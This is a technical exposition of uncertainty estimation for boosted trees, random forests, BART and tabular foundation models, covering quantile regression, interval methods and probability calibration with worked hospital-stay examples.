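Methods such as NGBoost require the user to choose a family of distributions before training. Several alternatives do not, and some of them estimate the spread from an ordinary squared-error ensemble after training. Depending on the method, the spread can represent noise in the outcome, error in the model, or a mixture of the two that has to be tuned to the right scale.

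### Boosting the quantiles

Boosted trees can minimize the pinball loss instead of the squared error. If one raises the stated quantile $q$ slightly, the loss at level $\tau$ grows at the rate $1-\tau$ when the outcome lies below $q$ and shrinks at the rate $\tau$ when it lies above. The expected loss therefore changes at the rate

$$(1-\tau)\,F(q)-\tau\,\big(1-F(q)\big)=F(q)-\tau,$$

which is zero where $q$ is the $\tau$-quantile. Two such models, at 5% and 95%, give a 90% prediction interval without any assumption about the shape of the distribution.

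Modelling quantiles directly suits users who need only a few of them. In *Fast calibrated additive quantile regression*, Fasiolo, Wood and colleagues (2017) worked with Électricité de France, whose production planning depends mostly on the tails of electricity demand because overestimating and underestimating demand have very different costs. They argue that modelling the whole distribution may be too ambitious for data from single households, and that modelling only the relevant quantiles can be better.

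The pinball loss is awkward for boosting because its gradient takes only two values. At $\tau=0.95$, an outcome above $q$ pushes $q$ up with weight 0.95 and an outcome below pushes $q$ down with weight 0.05, regardless of its distance from $q$. With plain gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.1, a leaf whose outcomes all lie below $q$ would lower $q$ by 0.005 days per round, so a correction of 10 days would take 2,000 rounds. The second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so it can't be used to choose a better step size. Common implementations therefore use the gradients only to choose the splits, then set each leaf's value to the $\tau$-quantile of its residuals.

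The resulting intervals are usually too narrow if the leaves are small. In a leaf with ten training cases, minimizing the pinball loss puts the 5% quantile at the smallest outcome and the 95% quantile at the largest. A new outcome falls between them only 82% of the time. With enough rounds, both quantile models can fit every training outcome exactly, and the interval shrinks to a point.

Extreme quantiles are harder to estimate because few outcomes fall near them. With 10,000 outcomes from a standard normal distribution, the standard error is 0.013 for the estimated median, 0.037 for the 99% quantile and 0.094 for the 99.9% quantile. Only about ten outcomes lie beyond the 99.9% quantile, and a tree has to divide them among its leaves. Fasiolo and colleagues show that a smoothed version of the pinball loss estimates quantiles somewhat more accurately in large samples than the pinball loss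 itself, although their result is for sums of smooth curves, not trees.

Separately trained quantiles can also cross. Suppose the model for the 80% quantile splits by age and predicts 14 days for old patients, while the model for the 90% quantile splits by diagnosis and predicts 11 days for mild cases. An old patient with a mild diagnosis then has an 80% quantile of 14 days and a 90% quantile of 11 days, which is impossible in any distribution. *Probabilistic Gradient Boosting Machines for Large-Scale Probabilistic Regression* (Sprangers, Schelter and de Rijke, 2021) reports that LightGBM and XGBoost needed a separate model for each quantile at the time. XGBoost now accepts several quantile levels in one run, and CatBoost can predict several quantiles from shared trees. This saves work and probably makes crossing rarer, but the quantiles can still cross.

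Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, describe two repairs. If the predictions at 70%, 80% and 90% are 12, 14 and 11 days, sorting gives 11, 12 and 14. Isotonic regression instead finds the closest non-decreasing values in squared distance, which are 12, 12.5 and 12.5. Sorting has a useful property that follows from writing the pinball loss as

$$\ell_\tau(q,y)=\max(q-y,\,0)-\tau\,(q-y).$$

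The first term, summed over all levels, is the same in any order, and $\sum_k\tau_k q_k$ is largest when the quantiles are in order, so sorting can never increase the total loss, whatever the outcome. But sorting only makes the quantiles consistent with each other, and if all of them were too low before, they will still be too low afterwards.

### Quantile regression forests

A random forest's prediction is a weighted average of training outcomes, and Meinshausen's quantile regression forest (2006) uses the same weights to build a distribution. If $A_b(x)$ is the leaf of tree $b$ that contains the new case, and $|A_b(x)|$ the number of training cases in it, training case $i$ has weight

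$$w_i(x)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\mathbf 1\{x_i\in A_b(x)\}}{|A_b(x)|},$$

and the estimated distribution is

$$\hat F(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i(x)\,\mathbf 1\{y_i\le y\}.$$

Here is an example with five training patients and three trees, each grown, for simplicity, on all five. The new patient shares a leaf with three of them in the first tree, two in the second and four in the third:

| Stay (days) | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Weight | Cumulative |
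|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

An ordinary forest would report only the weighted mean, 10.6 days. The quantile forest also gives a median of 8 days, a 25% probability of more than 10 days, and a 90% interval from 5 to 20 days. It gives zero probability to a stay of 21 days because its distribution cannot extend beyond the training outcomes.

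The spread reflects noise plus any differences in expected outcome among the cases that share leaves with the new one. Those differences grow with the size of the leaves. Suppose a single tree has a leaf in which the expected stay rises steadily by 6 days from the youngest patient to the oldest, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 day. The outcomes in that leaf have a standard deviation of 2 days, and their central 90% range extends 3.2 days to either side of the middle. Coverage is 90% over the whole leaf, but 99.9% for patients in the middle of the age range and 59% for the youngest and oldest.

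A forest reduces this effect because its trees put the boundaries in different places. Most patients are near the middle of their weighted neighbours, so their intervals are too wide but well centred. The oldest patients have neighbours only on one side, so their intervals are shifted towards the stays of younger patients.

Small leaves reduce this problem but provide fewer cases for estimating the quantiles. If the weight is spread evenly over 100 comparable cases, the range from their 5% to their 95% quantile contains a new outcome 89% of the time. With 20 cases, this falls to 86%. The best leaf size is probably larger for a distribution than for a mean, because averaging over trees reduces noise in the mean, while estimating quantiles requires enough distinct outcomes.

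The trees can also miss differences in spread, because they choose splits that reduce squared error. The two groups of patients from the first section both stay 15 days on average, with standard deviations of 1 and 5 days. A split between them hardly reduces the squared error, so the forest may not separate them and may give both the same mixed distribution. Alakuş, Larocque and Labbe (2021), in *RFpredInterval*, point to generalized random forests as an alternative. These use the same kind of weights but choose splits based on differences in quantiles.

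Other forest methods use errors in place of outcomes. Adding the quantiles of all training cases' out-of-bag errors to each new prediction gives every case an interval of the same width. Lu and Hardin (2021) use only the out-of-bag errors of cases that share leaves with the new one. In the example of the 6-day leaf, this removes most of the excess width, provided the forest's predictions follow the rise in expected stay. The intervals can also extend beyond the range of the training outcomes. Alakuş and colleagues fit a second forest to the out-of-bag errors of the first. They use it to correct bias in the prediction and to find the new case's neighbours, then take the shortest range that contains the required share of the neighbours' remaining errors.

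They also argue that a new case resembles a tree's out-of-bag cases more than the cases used to grow the tree. That seems right, because the outcomes of the cases used to grow the tree affected where its leaves are.

### IBUG: neighbours in a boosted model

Brophy and Lowd's IBUG method extends the idea of neighbours to any boosted-tree model that predicts a mean. For each training case, it counts the trees in which that case shares a leaf with the new case, then picks the $k$ training cases with the highest counts. It uses the boosted prediction as the mean of the predictive distribution and the variance of the $k$ outcomes as its variance.

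We can apply this to the four patients and two trees from the first section. An 85-year-old with a predicted stay of 10 days shares both leaves with the 80-year-old who stayed 12 days, one leaf with the 70-year-old who stayed 6 days, and none with the other two. With $k=2$, the variance of 12 and 6 is 9, so IBUG would predict a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 3. With $k=4$, all four patients are neighbours, so the standard deviation is 3.74 for every prediction. With $k=1$, the variance is zero, so IBUG substitutes the smallest positive variance found on held-out data.

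So $k$ has much the same effect as leaf size in a forest. Brophy and Lowd choose the $k$ that scores best on held-out cases, and argue that the spread then reflects model error as well as noise. This is true on average, but a single $k$ can't add spread only for the patients whose predicted mean is unreliable.

The neighbours' outcomes also differ for reasons that the boosted model already accounts for. In the example, part of the variance of 9 comes from the ten-year age gap between the two patients, which the trees already use to predict different stays. IBUG also counts every shared leaf equally, while a quantile regression forest gives less weight to each case in a large leaf. LightGBM sometimes puts more than half of the training data in one leaf, and sharing such a leaf is weak evidence that two cases are similar. On some datasets the variance is systematically too large or too small,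 so the method includes a step that rescales it using held-out data.

Unlike NGBoost, Brophy and Lowd's IBUG lets the user choose the family of distributions after training. The user can fit a skewed distribution to the $k$ outcomes, or a smoothed histogram, which needs no family. But prediction is slow, because IBUG has to go through the training cases in every leaf that the new case reaches. Using only a subset of the trees speeds this up, and the first trees generally worked best.

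### PGBM: leaf values as random variables

Sprangers and colleagues get the spread from inside the leaves. In their method, PGBM, each leaf stores the variance of the residuals in it along with their mean, as if the leaf's value were a random draw. For a new case, the means add up as in ordinary boosting. The variance $s^2$ starts at zero, and each tree updates it by

$$s_m^2=s_{m-1}^2+\nu^2 v_m-2\,\nu\,\kappa\,s_{m-1}\sqrt{v_m},$$

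where $\nu$ is the learning rate, $v_m$ the variance stored in the leaf that the case reaches in tree $m$, and $\kappa$ an assumed correlation between successive trees.

In the four-patient example, with $\nu=0.5$ and $\kappa=0$, the 30-year-old shares the first tree's leaf with two others, and their residuals of −4, −2 and 0 have a sample variance of 4. The second tree's leaf has a variance of 2. The total variance is $0.25\times4+0.25\times2=1.5$, so the standard deviation is 1.2 days. The 80-year-old is alone in the first tree's leaf. If that leaf's variance is set to zero, the standard deviation is only 0.7 days, although the data contain the least information about patients of this age. Sprangers and colleagues acknowledge that a variance from a few cases may be inappropriate, and setting a minimum leaf size helps.

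It is not clear what this sum of variances represents. Suppose all leaves are large and the residuals in them have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, which is then the right standard deviation for a new outcome. With $\kappa=0$ and a learning rate of 0.1, $s$ is exactly $\sigma$ after 100 trees and more than $2\sigma$ after 500. With a positive $\kappa$, the correlation term makes $s$ level off at $\nu\sigma/(2\kappa)$. By default, $\kappa$ is a hundredth of the base-10 logarithm of the number of training cases, or 0.04 for 10,000 cases. At a learning rate of 0.1, $s$ is then about $0.75\sigma$ after 100 trees and $1.15\sigma$ after 500, and it approaches $1.25\sigma$ as more trees are added. Halving the learning rate to 0.05 with the same number of trees halves $s$, even though the noise has not changed.

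The leaves can therefore show which cases are noisier than others, but $\kappa$ has to set the overall width. Sprangers and colleagues call it critical for the quality of the distributions and found that values between 0.02 and 0.07 usually gave the best CRPS on held-out data. Anyone who changes the learning rate or the number of trees should retune $\kappa$.

PGBM also lets the user choose the distribution family after training, as long as a mean and a variance determine the distribution. The choice made little difference in the PGBM paper's tests. On a dataset of concrete strengths, for example, the held-out CRPS was between 2.19 and 2.21 for normal, logistic, Laplace and heavy-tailed Student's $t$ distributions. But the CRPS penalizes errors in the tails only lightly, so the choice could still matter for a 99% interval.

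### Virtual ensembles in CatBoost

A direct way to measure model error is to train ten models with different random seeds and compare their predictions. Malinin and colleagues proposed a cheaper version for CatBoost in 2021, a virtual ensemble, whose members are all parts of one model. From a model with 1,000 trees, for example, one could take the first 600, the first 700, and so on up to all 1,000. Each member $j$ of the $M$ members predicts a mean $\mu_j$ and a noise variance $\sigma_j^2$, much as NGBoost does. The variance of their mixture is

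$$\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M\sigma_j^2+\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M(\mu_j-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

The first term is the fitted noise, and the second is the disagreement among the members, which represents model error. As Brophy and Lowd describe the method, it uses only the average of the predicted variances, which leaves out the disagreement.

The members of a virtual ensemble share most of their trees, so their disagreement is often too small to matter. If boosting with a learning rate of 0.01 gives the 80-year-old a separate leaf in every tree, the predicted stay is 11.96 days after 500 rounds and 12.00 after 1,000. Versions of the model cut off anywhere in between differ by at most 0.04 days, although the prediction relies on a single patient. CatBoost can counteract this by adding random noise during training, which makes the truncated models resemble draws from a Bayesian posterior distribution if training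 runs long enough. Fang, Tan and Hooker (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression*, note that virtual ensembles have no formal guarantees. In practice, most of the predictive distribution's width probably comes from the fitted noise variance, which can shrink around memorized cases for the same reasons as in NGBoost.

### BART

Bayesian additive regression trees, or BART, which Chipman, George and McCulloch introduced in 2010, treat the trees themselves as uncertain. The model is

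$$Y=\sum_{j=1}^{m}g_j(x)+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2),$$

with a prior distribution over the trees $g_j$ and over $\sigma$. The prior favours small trees. With the standard settings, a node at depth $d$ splits with probability $0.95/(1+d)^2$, which is 95% at the root, 24% one level down and 11% below that. The prior also keeps the leaf values close to zero, so that each of the 200 or so trees contributes only a little.

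An algorithm then visits the trees in turn. It proposes a small change to a tree, such as adding or removing a split, and accepts it with a probability that depends on the prior and on how well the changed tree explains the residuals left by the others. It then draws new leaf values, and after a pass through all the trees, a new $\sigma$. Once the early passes no longer matter, each pass gives one draw from the posterior distribution, consisting of a function $f_s$ and a noise level $\sigma_s$. The predictive distribution averages over $S$ such draws:

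$$F(y\mid x)=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S\Phi\!\left(\frac{y-f_s(x)}{\sigma_s}\right).$$

Its spread includes both model error, through the variation in $f_s(x)$, and noise, through $\sigma_s$. Software often reports intervals for $f(x)$ alone, which leave out the noise and are far too narrow for new outcomes.

Standard BART has a single $\sigma$ for all cases, so it has the same fault as the pooled spread in the first section. Even if it has learned the means well, its intervals can have nearly the right coverage overall while being too wide for patients with little noise and too narrow for the rest. More data would not help, because the model assumes the same variance for every case. A later version of BART addresses this particular fault by using a second set of trees to model the variance.

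The other common weakness is that the algorithm can get stuck among similar trees, so the draws of $f_s(x)$ vary too little and understate model error. Running several chains from different starting points can reveal this problem.

### Intervals from a limit theorem

Classical statistics derives intervals from the approximate distribution of an estimate in large samples. This is difficult for boosting because each tree depends on all the earlier ones. Fang and colleagues build on Boulevard, a modified form of boosting by Zhou and Hooker (2022) that averages the trees instead of adding them up. The average converges as the number of trees grows, so its distribution can be analyzed.

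Averaging has a side effect. Each new tree fits the residuals from the current prediction $\hat f$, so with $f$ as the true mean and $\lambda$ as the learning rate, the prediction settles where

$$\hat f=\lambda\,(f-\hat f),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \hat f=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,f .$$

This is at most half of the true value. Scaling the prediction back up also scales up its error. Fang and colleagues offer two improvements. One computes the residuals from a random fraction $q$ of the earlier trees, which raises the recovered share to $\lambda/(1+\lambda q)$. The other grows several trees in parallel in each round and needs no rescaling.

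In both versions, the prediction converges to a weighted sum of the training outcomes, $\sum_i r_i(x)\,y_i$, as the number of trees grows. The weights depend on how often the training cases share leaves with each other and with $x$. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in this sum has standard deviation $\sigma v(x)$, with $v(x)=\sqrt{\sum_i r_i(x)^2}$. The theorem says that the prediction is approximately normal around the true mean with this standard deviation, once the sample is large enough. Three kinds of interval follow. The half-widths below are for the parallel version, and the example has a 95% level, an estimated noise level $\hat\sigma$ of 2 days and $v(x)=0.2$:

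| Interval | Meant to contain | Half-width | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | the true mean at $x$ | $1.96\,\hat\sigma\,v(x)$ | 0.8 days |
| Reproduction | the prediction of a model trained on a new sample | $1.96\,\hat\sigma\,v(x)\sqrt2$ | 1.1 days |
| Prediction | the outcome of a new case | $1.96\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{1+v(x)^2}$ | 4.0 days |

The factor $\sqrt2$ arises because two independently trained models each have an error, and the variances of these errors add. Only the prediction interval is comparable to what the other methods produce.

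The proof makes strong assumptions. The structure of the trees must be independent of the outcomes that determine the leaf values, which is possible if separate data are used for the structure and the leaf values. From some round onward, the tree structures must also be independent draws from a fixed distribution. XGBoost and LightGBM, as normally run, satisfy neither condition. Fang and colleagues report that their algorithms also perform well in experiments without the adjustments that enforce these conditions.

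Convergence is slow when there are many features. With $d$ features, $v(x)$ shrinks like $n^{-1/(2(d+1))}$, so halving the width of a confidence interval takes 16 times as much data with one feature and about four million times as much with ten.

The prediction intervals have the same main weakness as those from standard BART. They use one $\hat\sigma$ for all cases, so nominal coverage at every feature value depends on the noise having the same variance everywhere. The authors point out that their intervals, unlike the simplest conformal ones, differ in width from case to case, but this variation reflects only model error. If $v(x)$ doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the prediction interval in the example becomes only 6% wider.

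The formula for the version with random subsets of trees also seems to contain an error. It multiplies the whole half-width of the prediction interval by the rescaling factor $(1+\lambda q)/\lambda$, but rescaling a prediction does not change the noise in a new outcome. With the settings of the main coverage experiment, the factor is 2.4, and the intervals would be roughly twice as wide as they should be. A further step would hide this error by widening or narrowing the intervals until they have the right coverage on a calibration set. After that step, the prediction intervals in the experiment performed very well. The reproduction intervals and the confidence intervals at individual feature values had coverage below their nominal level.

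### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a pretrained neural network that takes the training table and the features of a new case as input and returns a predictive distribution directly, with no training on the hospital's data. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) presents the latest version of the best-known family, which handles tables with up to a million rows.

TabPFN divides the range of outcomes into fixed bins and predicts a probability for each. Within a bin the density is constant, and *FIRE* (2026) describes how quantiles follow by interpolating the cumulative probabilities. Suppose the network gives 10% to a stay of 0 to 2 days, 30% to 2 to 4 days, 40% to 4 to 8 days and 20% to 8 to 16 days. The cumulative probability is 80% at 8 days, and half of the last bin's probability is needed to reach 90%, so the 90% quantile is 12 days. (The real bins are much finer.)

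A binned distribution can take almost any shape. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) gives an example with a two-peaked outcome, where the mean lies in the gap between the peaks and TabPFN's distribution closely follows both. A normal distribution would have its highest density in the gap.

TabICLv2 predicts 999 quantiles instead, from 0.1% to 99.9%. Qu and colleagues trained it to minimize the sum of the pinball losses, which is nearly proportional to the CRPS, whereas TabPFN is trained on bins with a loss that corresponds to the log score. They chose quantiles because these gave more accurate point predictions in preliminary experiments, but that is little evidence about calibration. The predicted quantiles rarely cross, and sorting them corrects any that do.

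Beyond the outermost quantiles, TabICLv2 attaches exponential tails, with a scale estimated from the last 20 quantiles on each side. If the 99.9% quantile is 40 days and the scale is 2 days, the 99.99% quantile is $40+2\ln 10\approx 44.6$ days. This works for tails that fall off at least roughly exponentially. If the probability of exceeding $y$ days instead fell in proportion to $1/y^2$, the true 99.99% quantile would be about 126 days.

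Any density computed from these outputs depends partly on the conversion method. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (2026) interpolates TabPFN's bin densities on a grid of 200 points and numerically differentiates an interpolated distribution function for TabICL. The log score can therefore penalize the network for errors introduced by the conversion. Coverage and PIT values are less sensitive to the conversion because they require only cumulative probabilities.

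### Why simulated tables could give calibrated distributions

These networks learn from millions of simulated tables. For each table, a program draws a random mechanism that links features and outcomes, generates cases from it, and hides some of the outcomes. The network, with parameters $\theta$, sees the remaining cases $D$ and the features $x$ of a hidden one, and states a distribution $q_\theta$. In the usual version, training minimizes the average log score

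$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_\theta(y\mid x,D)\big]$$

over all simulated tables. Since the log score is proper, the best possible answer for given $x$ and $D$ is the true distribution of $y$ across all the simulated tables that could have produced them. In Bayesian terms this is the posterior predictive distribution, with the simulation program as the prior. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes the first TabPFN in these terms, as approximating Bayesian inference in a single pass.

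Such a distribution includes model error automatically. Suppose each simulated table contains the stays of four patients from one hospital. The hospitals' mean stays are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 days, and individual stays vary around their hospital's mean with the same standard deviation. The best forecast for a fifth patient has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{25+25/5}\approx5.5$ days, because four patients leave the hospital's mean uncertain. A network whose forecast had a standard deviation of 5 days would get a worse score, and its 90% intervals would contain 87% of outcomes. Training moves the forecast's standard deviation towards 5.5 days without anyone deriving the formula. With 99 patients in each table, the network would learn a standard deviation of 5.02 days.

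This is a good argument for calibration on simulated tables, but it applies to a real table only as far as the simulation includes tables like it. If the noise in every simulated table had a standard deviation of 5 days, the network would not learn to estimate the noise from the table. At a real hospital where the standard deviation was 10 days, its 90% intervals would then contain about 59% of outcomes, however many past patients the table listed. Developers therefore make the simulated mechanisms as varied as they can. Even then, the argument supports calibration only on average over the simulated tables, and distributions that are too wide for some tables can offset ones that are too narrow for others.

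The network also has to come close to the best possible answer, and it is less certain to do so for tables unlike those in its training. TabICLv2 was trained on tables with between about 300 and 48,000 training rows, so its predictions for a table with 50 rows or a million are extrapolations. Qu and colleagues found that its distributions closely matched the true ones in four simulated problems with one feature, including one where the noise grows towards the edges and one with heavy tails, but these are easy cases for a network that learned from simulations.

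Some developers and users train the networks further on real tables, and the scoring rule then matters again. Landsgesell and colleagues fine-tuned TabPFN and TabICL with several proper scoring rules and found that the choice of rule affected how well the models did on the other rules. Training on a given rule did not always give the best result on that rule, so they suggest using held-out data to choose the training rule.

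## Class probabilities from boosted trees and random forests

Boosted trees and forests also answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient will stay longer than ten days. The predictive distribution is then a single number $p$, the stated probability of yes. A model is calibrated if

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y=1\mid p(X)=p\big)=p$$

for every probability $p$ that it states, so 30% of the patients with a stated probability of 30% should stay longer than ten days. This is auto-calibration, which is close to impossible to check for numerical outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome, one can group patients with similar probabilities and count.

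### Reliability diagrams, the Brier score and ECE

A reliability diagram sorts the cases into bins by predicted probability, for example ten bins of width 0.1, and plots the share of yes outcomes in each bin against the mean predicted probability. The points of a calibrated model lie near the diagonal. The curve is flatter than the diagonal for an overconfident model, because its low probabilities are too low and its high ones too high, and steeper for an underconfident model.

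The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin $b$ weighted by its number of cases $n_b$. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar y_b-\bar p_b\big|,\qquad \text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_i(p_i-y_i)^2 .$$

Here are ten patients, with 1 for a stay longer than ten days:

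| Stated probability | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Brier score is 0.15, compared with 0.25 for a model that states 50% for everyone. The ECE depends on the bins:

| Equally filled bins | ECE | Average ECE if the stated probabilities were exactly right |
|---|---|---|
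| 1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin when the expected calibration error (ECE) is computed with few bins. With many bins, the ECE mostly measures noise, and even a perfectly calibrated model gets a high value. This noise shrinks as the test set grows, so two ECE values are comparable only if they come from the same bins and similar numbers of cases.

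The ECE is also not a proper scoring rule. A model that predicts the overall frequency for every case, like the climatological forecaster, has an ECE near zero. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) included such a model among 21 classifiers, and it had the best average rank on a measure related to the ECE. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) therefore evaluates a correction by how much it improves a proper score such as the Brier score, which also gets worse if the correction makes the model distinguish cases less well.

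### Boosting with exponential loss

In *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) trained ten kinds of classifier on 4,000 cases from each of eight problems and drew reliability diagrams from large test sets. The diagrams for boosted trees had the same S shape on seven of the eight problems. Few predicted probabilities were near 0 or 1, and the observed frequencies were much closer to 0 or 1 than the predictions were.

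Their boosted trees came from AdaBoost, an early boosting algorithm in which each tree votes +1 for yes or −1 for no. The votes are added up with weights to give a total $F$, and the algorithm reduces the average of $e^{-yF}$, where $y$ is also +1 or −1. Among cases with a true probability $p$ of yes, the expected loss is $p\,e^{-F}+(1-p)\,e^{F}$, which is lowest at

$$F=\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

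So $F$ estimates half the log odds. But the raw prediction that Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana plotted was the weighted share of trees that vote yes. If the weights add up to 5 and $F=1.1$, that share is 61%, while inverting the formula gives a probability of 90%. At $F=-1.1$ the share is 39% and the probability is 10%. Plotting the probability against the share gives an S-shaped curve.

The training process also makes unanimous votes rare. When AdaBoost grows its next tree, each case has weight $e^{-yF}$. A correctly classified patient with $yF=2$ has a weight of 0.14, and a misclassified one with $yF=-0.5$ has a weight of 1.65, twelve times as much. Later trees therefore mainly fit the hard patients and can misclassify the easy ones with little increase in weighted error. A companion paper, *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012), which Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana first presented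 in 2005, shows that, on one problem, the predictions move further from 0 and 1 as the number of trees grows from 1 to 1,024.

### Why forests avoid the extremes

A random forest estimates class probabilities by averaging the class frequencies in the leaves that a case reaches. Single trees are overconfident. As Obregon (2026) notes in *RCProb*, a leaf with five training cases, all of one class, gives that class a probability of 100%. Averaging over trees corrects this overconfidence, but sometimes makes the forest underconfident.

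Suppose a patient has almost no chance of a long stay. The forest predicts 0% only if every tree does. If an unlucky resample or an unhelpful subset of features leads 8% of the trees to put the patient in a leaf containing only long stays, and the other trees predict 0%, the forest predicts 8%. No tree can predict less than 0% to offset this. Near 0 and 1, errors in the trees therefore push the average only towards the middle.

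Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found the effect strongest in random forests. The trees in a forest vary more than those in plain bagging, which resamples the cases but lets each split use every feature. Their forests were well calibrated on some problems, but had mildly S-shaped calibration curves on others. Of the ten methods they compared, forests, bagged trees and neural networks gave the best probabilities before any correction.

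### Boosting with log loss

XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost normally use the log loss for yes-or-no outcomes. The sum of the trees, $F$, then estimates the full log odds, and the library converts it to a probability with $p=1/(1+e^{-F})$. Since this doesn't treat a vote share as a probability, there is no reason to expect the S shape.

Boosting can make probabilities overconfident. Suppose five patients who all had long stays share a leaf in every tree. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no penalty on leaf values, XGBoost's steps would raise their predicted probability $p$ from 50% to 99.7% in 50 rounds and to 99.998% in 100. Yet if the true probability for such patients is 80%, all five would have long stays about a third of the time. XGBoost's minimum child weight limits this overconfidence by requiring the sum of $p(1-p)$ over the cases in a leaf to be at least 1 by default. The five patients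 can't have a leaf to themselves once their predicted probability exceeds 72%, although larger leaves can still raise it.

The companion paper compared both kinds of boosting on the eight problems. The table gives the mean cross-entropy, which is the log score up to a constant factor, for single-split trees and for full trees:

| Method | Single-split trees | Full trees |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential loss, share of votes | 0.607 | 0.484 |
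| Exponential loss, formula for $F$ inverted | 0.469 | 0.560 |
| Log loss | 0.491 | 0.499 |
| Exponential loss, then Platt scaling | 0.464 | 0.380 |
| Exponential loss, then isotonic regression | 0.466 | 0.381 |

With single-split trees, the theory holds, and inverting the formula works nearly as well as a correction learned from data. Full trees can separate the training classes perfectly, which drives $F$ towards infinity and the probabilities to 0 and 1. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana saw this with the log loss even though they chose the best number of rounds. Current libraries usually grow smaller trees and apply more penalties, so their default behaviour probably lies between the two columns.

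### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Both corrections use a calibration set or cross-validation to fit a function that maps the model's output to a better-calibrated probability. A boosted model may rank every positive case above every negative one in its training data, and a correction fitted to that data would then output only 0 and 1.

Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to the outputs $s$,

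$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{As+B}},$$

and chooses $A$ and $B$ to give the best log score on the calibration set. Instead of 1 and 0, it uses the slightly softer targets $(N_++1)/(N_++2)$ and $1/(N_-+2)$, where $N_+$ and $N_-$ count the yes and no cases. With 20 yes and 80 no cases, the targets are 0.955 and 0.012. This stops the curve from becoming infinitely steep when the calibration cases happen to separate perfectly.

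Such a curve corrects the S shape of AdaBoost's diagrams. For a model that already outputs probabilities, the result depends on the choice of $s$. If $s$ is the log odds, the correction multiplies it by a slope and adds a constant. With a constant of zero, a slope of 0.5 turns 99% into 91% and 90% into 75%, while a slope of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If $s$ is the probability itself, as it is in the popular library scikit-learn according to Berta and colleagues, no choice of $A$ and $B$ reproduces the original probabilities, so the correction distorts a model that was already calibrated.

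Kull, Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, use a more flexible curve with separate slopes for $\log p$ and $\log(1-p)$. The curve can also leave the probabilities unchanged. They found that it worked better than the logistic curve for AdaBoost.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher output never means a lower probability. Sort the calibration cases by output and start with each outcome as its own estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, merge the two and replace them by their average, and repeat until none is out of order. For the ten patients above, the outcomes in order are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The two pairs "1, 0" are each merged into 0.5, and the result is

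$$0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1 .$$

The Brier score on these ten patients falls from 0.15 to 0.10, but the fitted function implausibly assigns zero probability of a long stay to a patient whose original probability was 25%. If one such patient stays longer than ten days, the log score is infinite. Larger calibration sets make the steps finer, but the lowest and highest steps can still be exactly 0 and 1.

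Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana varied the size of the calibration set from 32 to 8,192 cases. Platt scaling had lower squared error than isotonic regression with fewer than roughly 200 to 1,000 cases, depending on the classifier. With 1,000 or more cases, isotonic regression was at least as good. In the companion paper, the crossover for boosted trees is at about 2,000 cases. After either correction, boosted trees had the best probabilities of the ten methods.

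### Do current models still need correcting?

The 2005 results made correction look almost mandatory for boosted trees. More recent tests are much less uniform. Sinaga and Nair (2025), in *CALIBRATION MEETS REALITY*, compared both corrections on five classifiers: a random forest, XGBoost, logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. They used repeated five-fold cross-validation on a synthetic dataset and on records of 1,000 German credit applicants. For the two tree ensembles, the average ECE was:

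| Data | Model | Uncorrected | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Random forest | 0.173 | 0.045 | 0.034 |
| Synthetic | XGBoost | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| German credit | Random forest | 0.049 | 0.052 | 0.053 |
| German credit | XGBoost | 0.185 | 0.044 | 0.050 |

The ranking of the two models reverses between the synthetic data and the credit risk data, and the mechanisms above can explain why. In the synthetic data a fixed rule determines the outcome, so the true probabilities are all 0 or 1. Extreme predictions are therefore correct, and the forest makes a serious error by pulling its predictions towards the middle. Credit risk is very noisy, so the forest's less extreme predictions are appropriate and XGBoost is overconfident. On four further datasets, the uncorrected model did best in 36% of the combinations of classifier and dataset.

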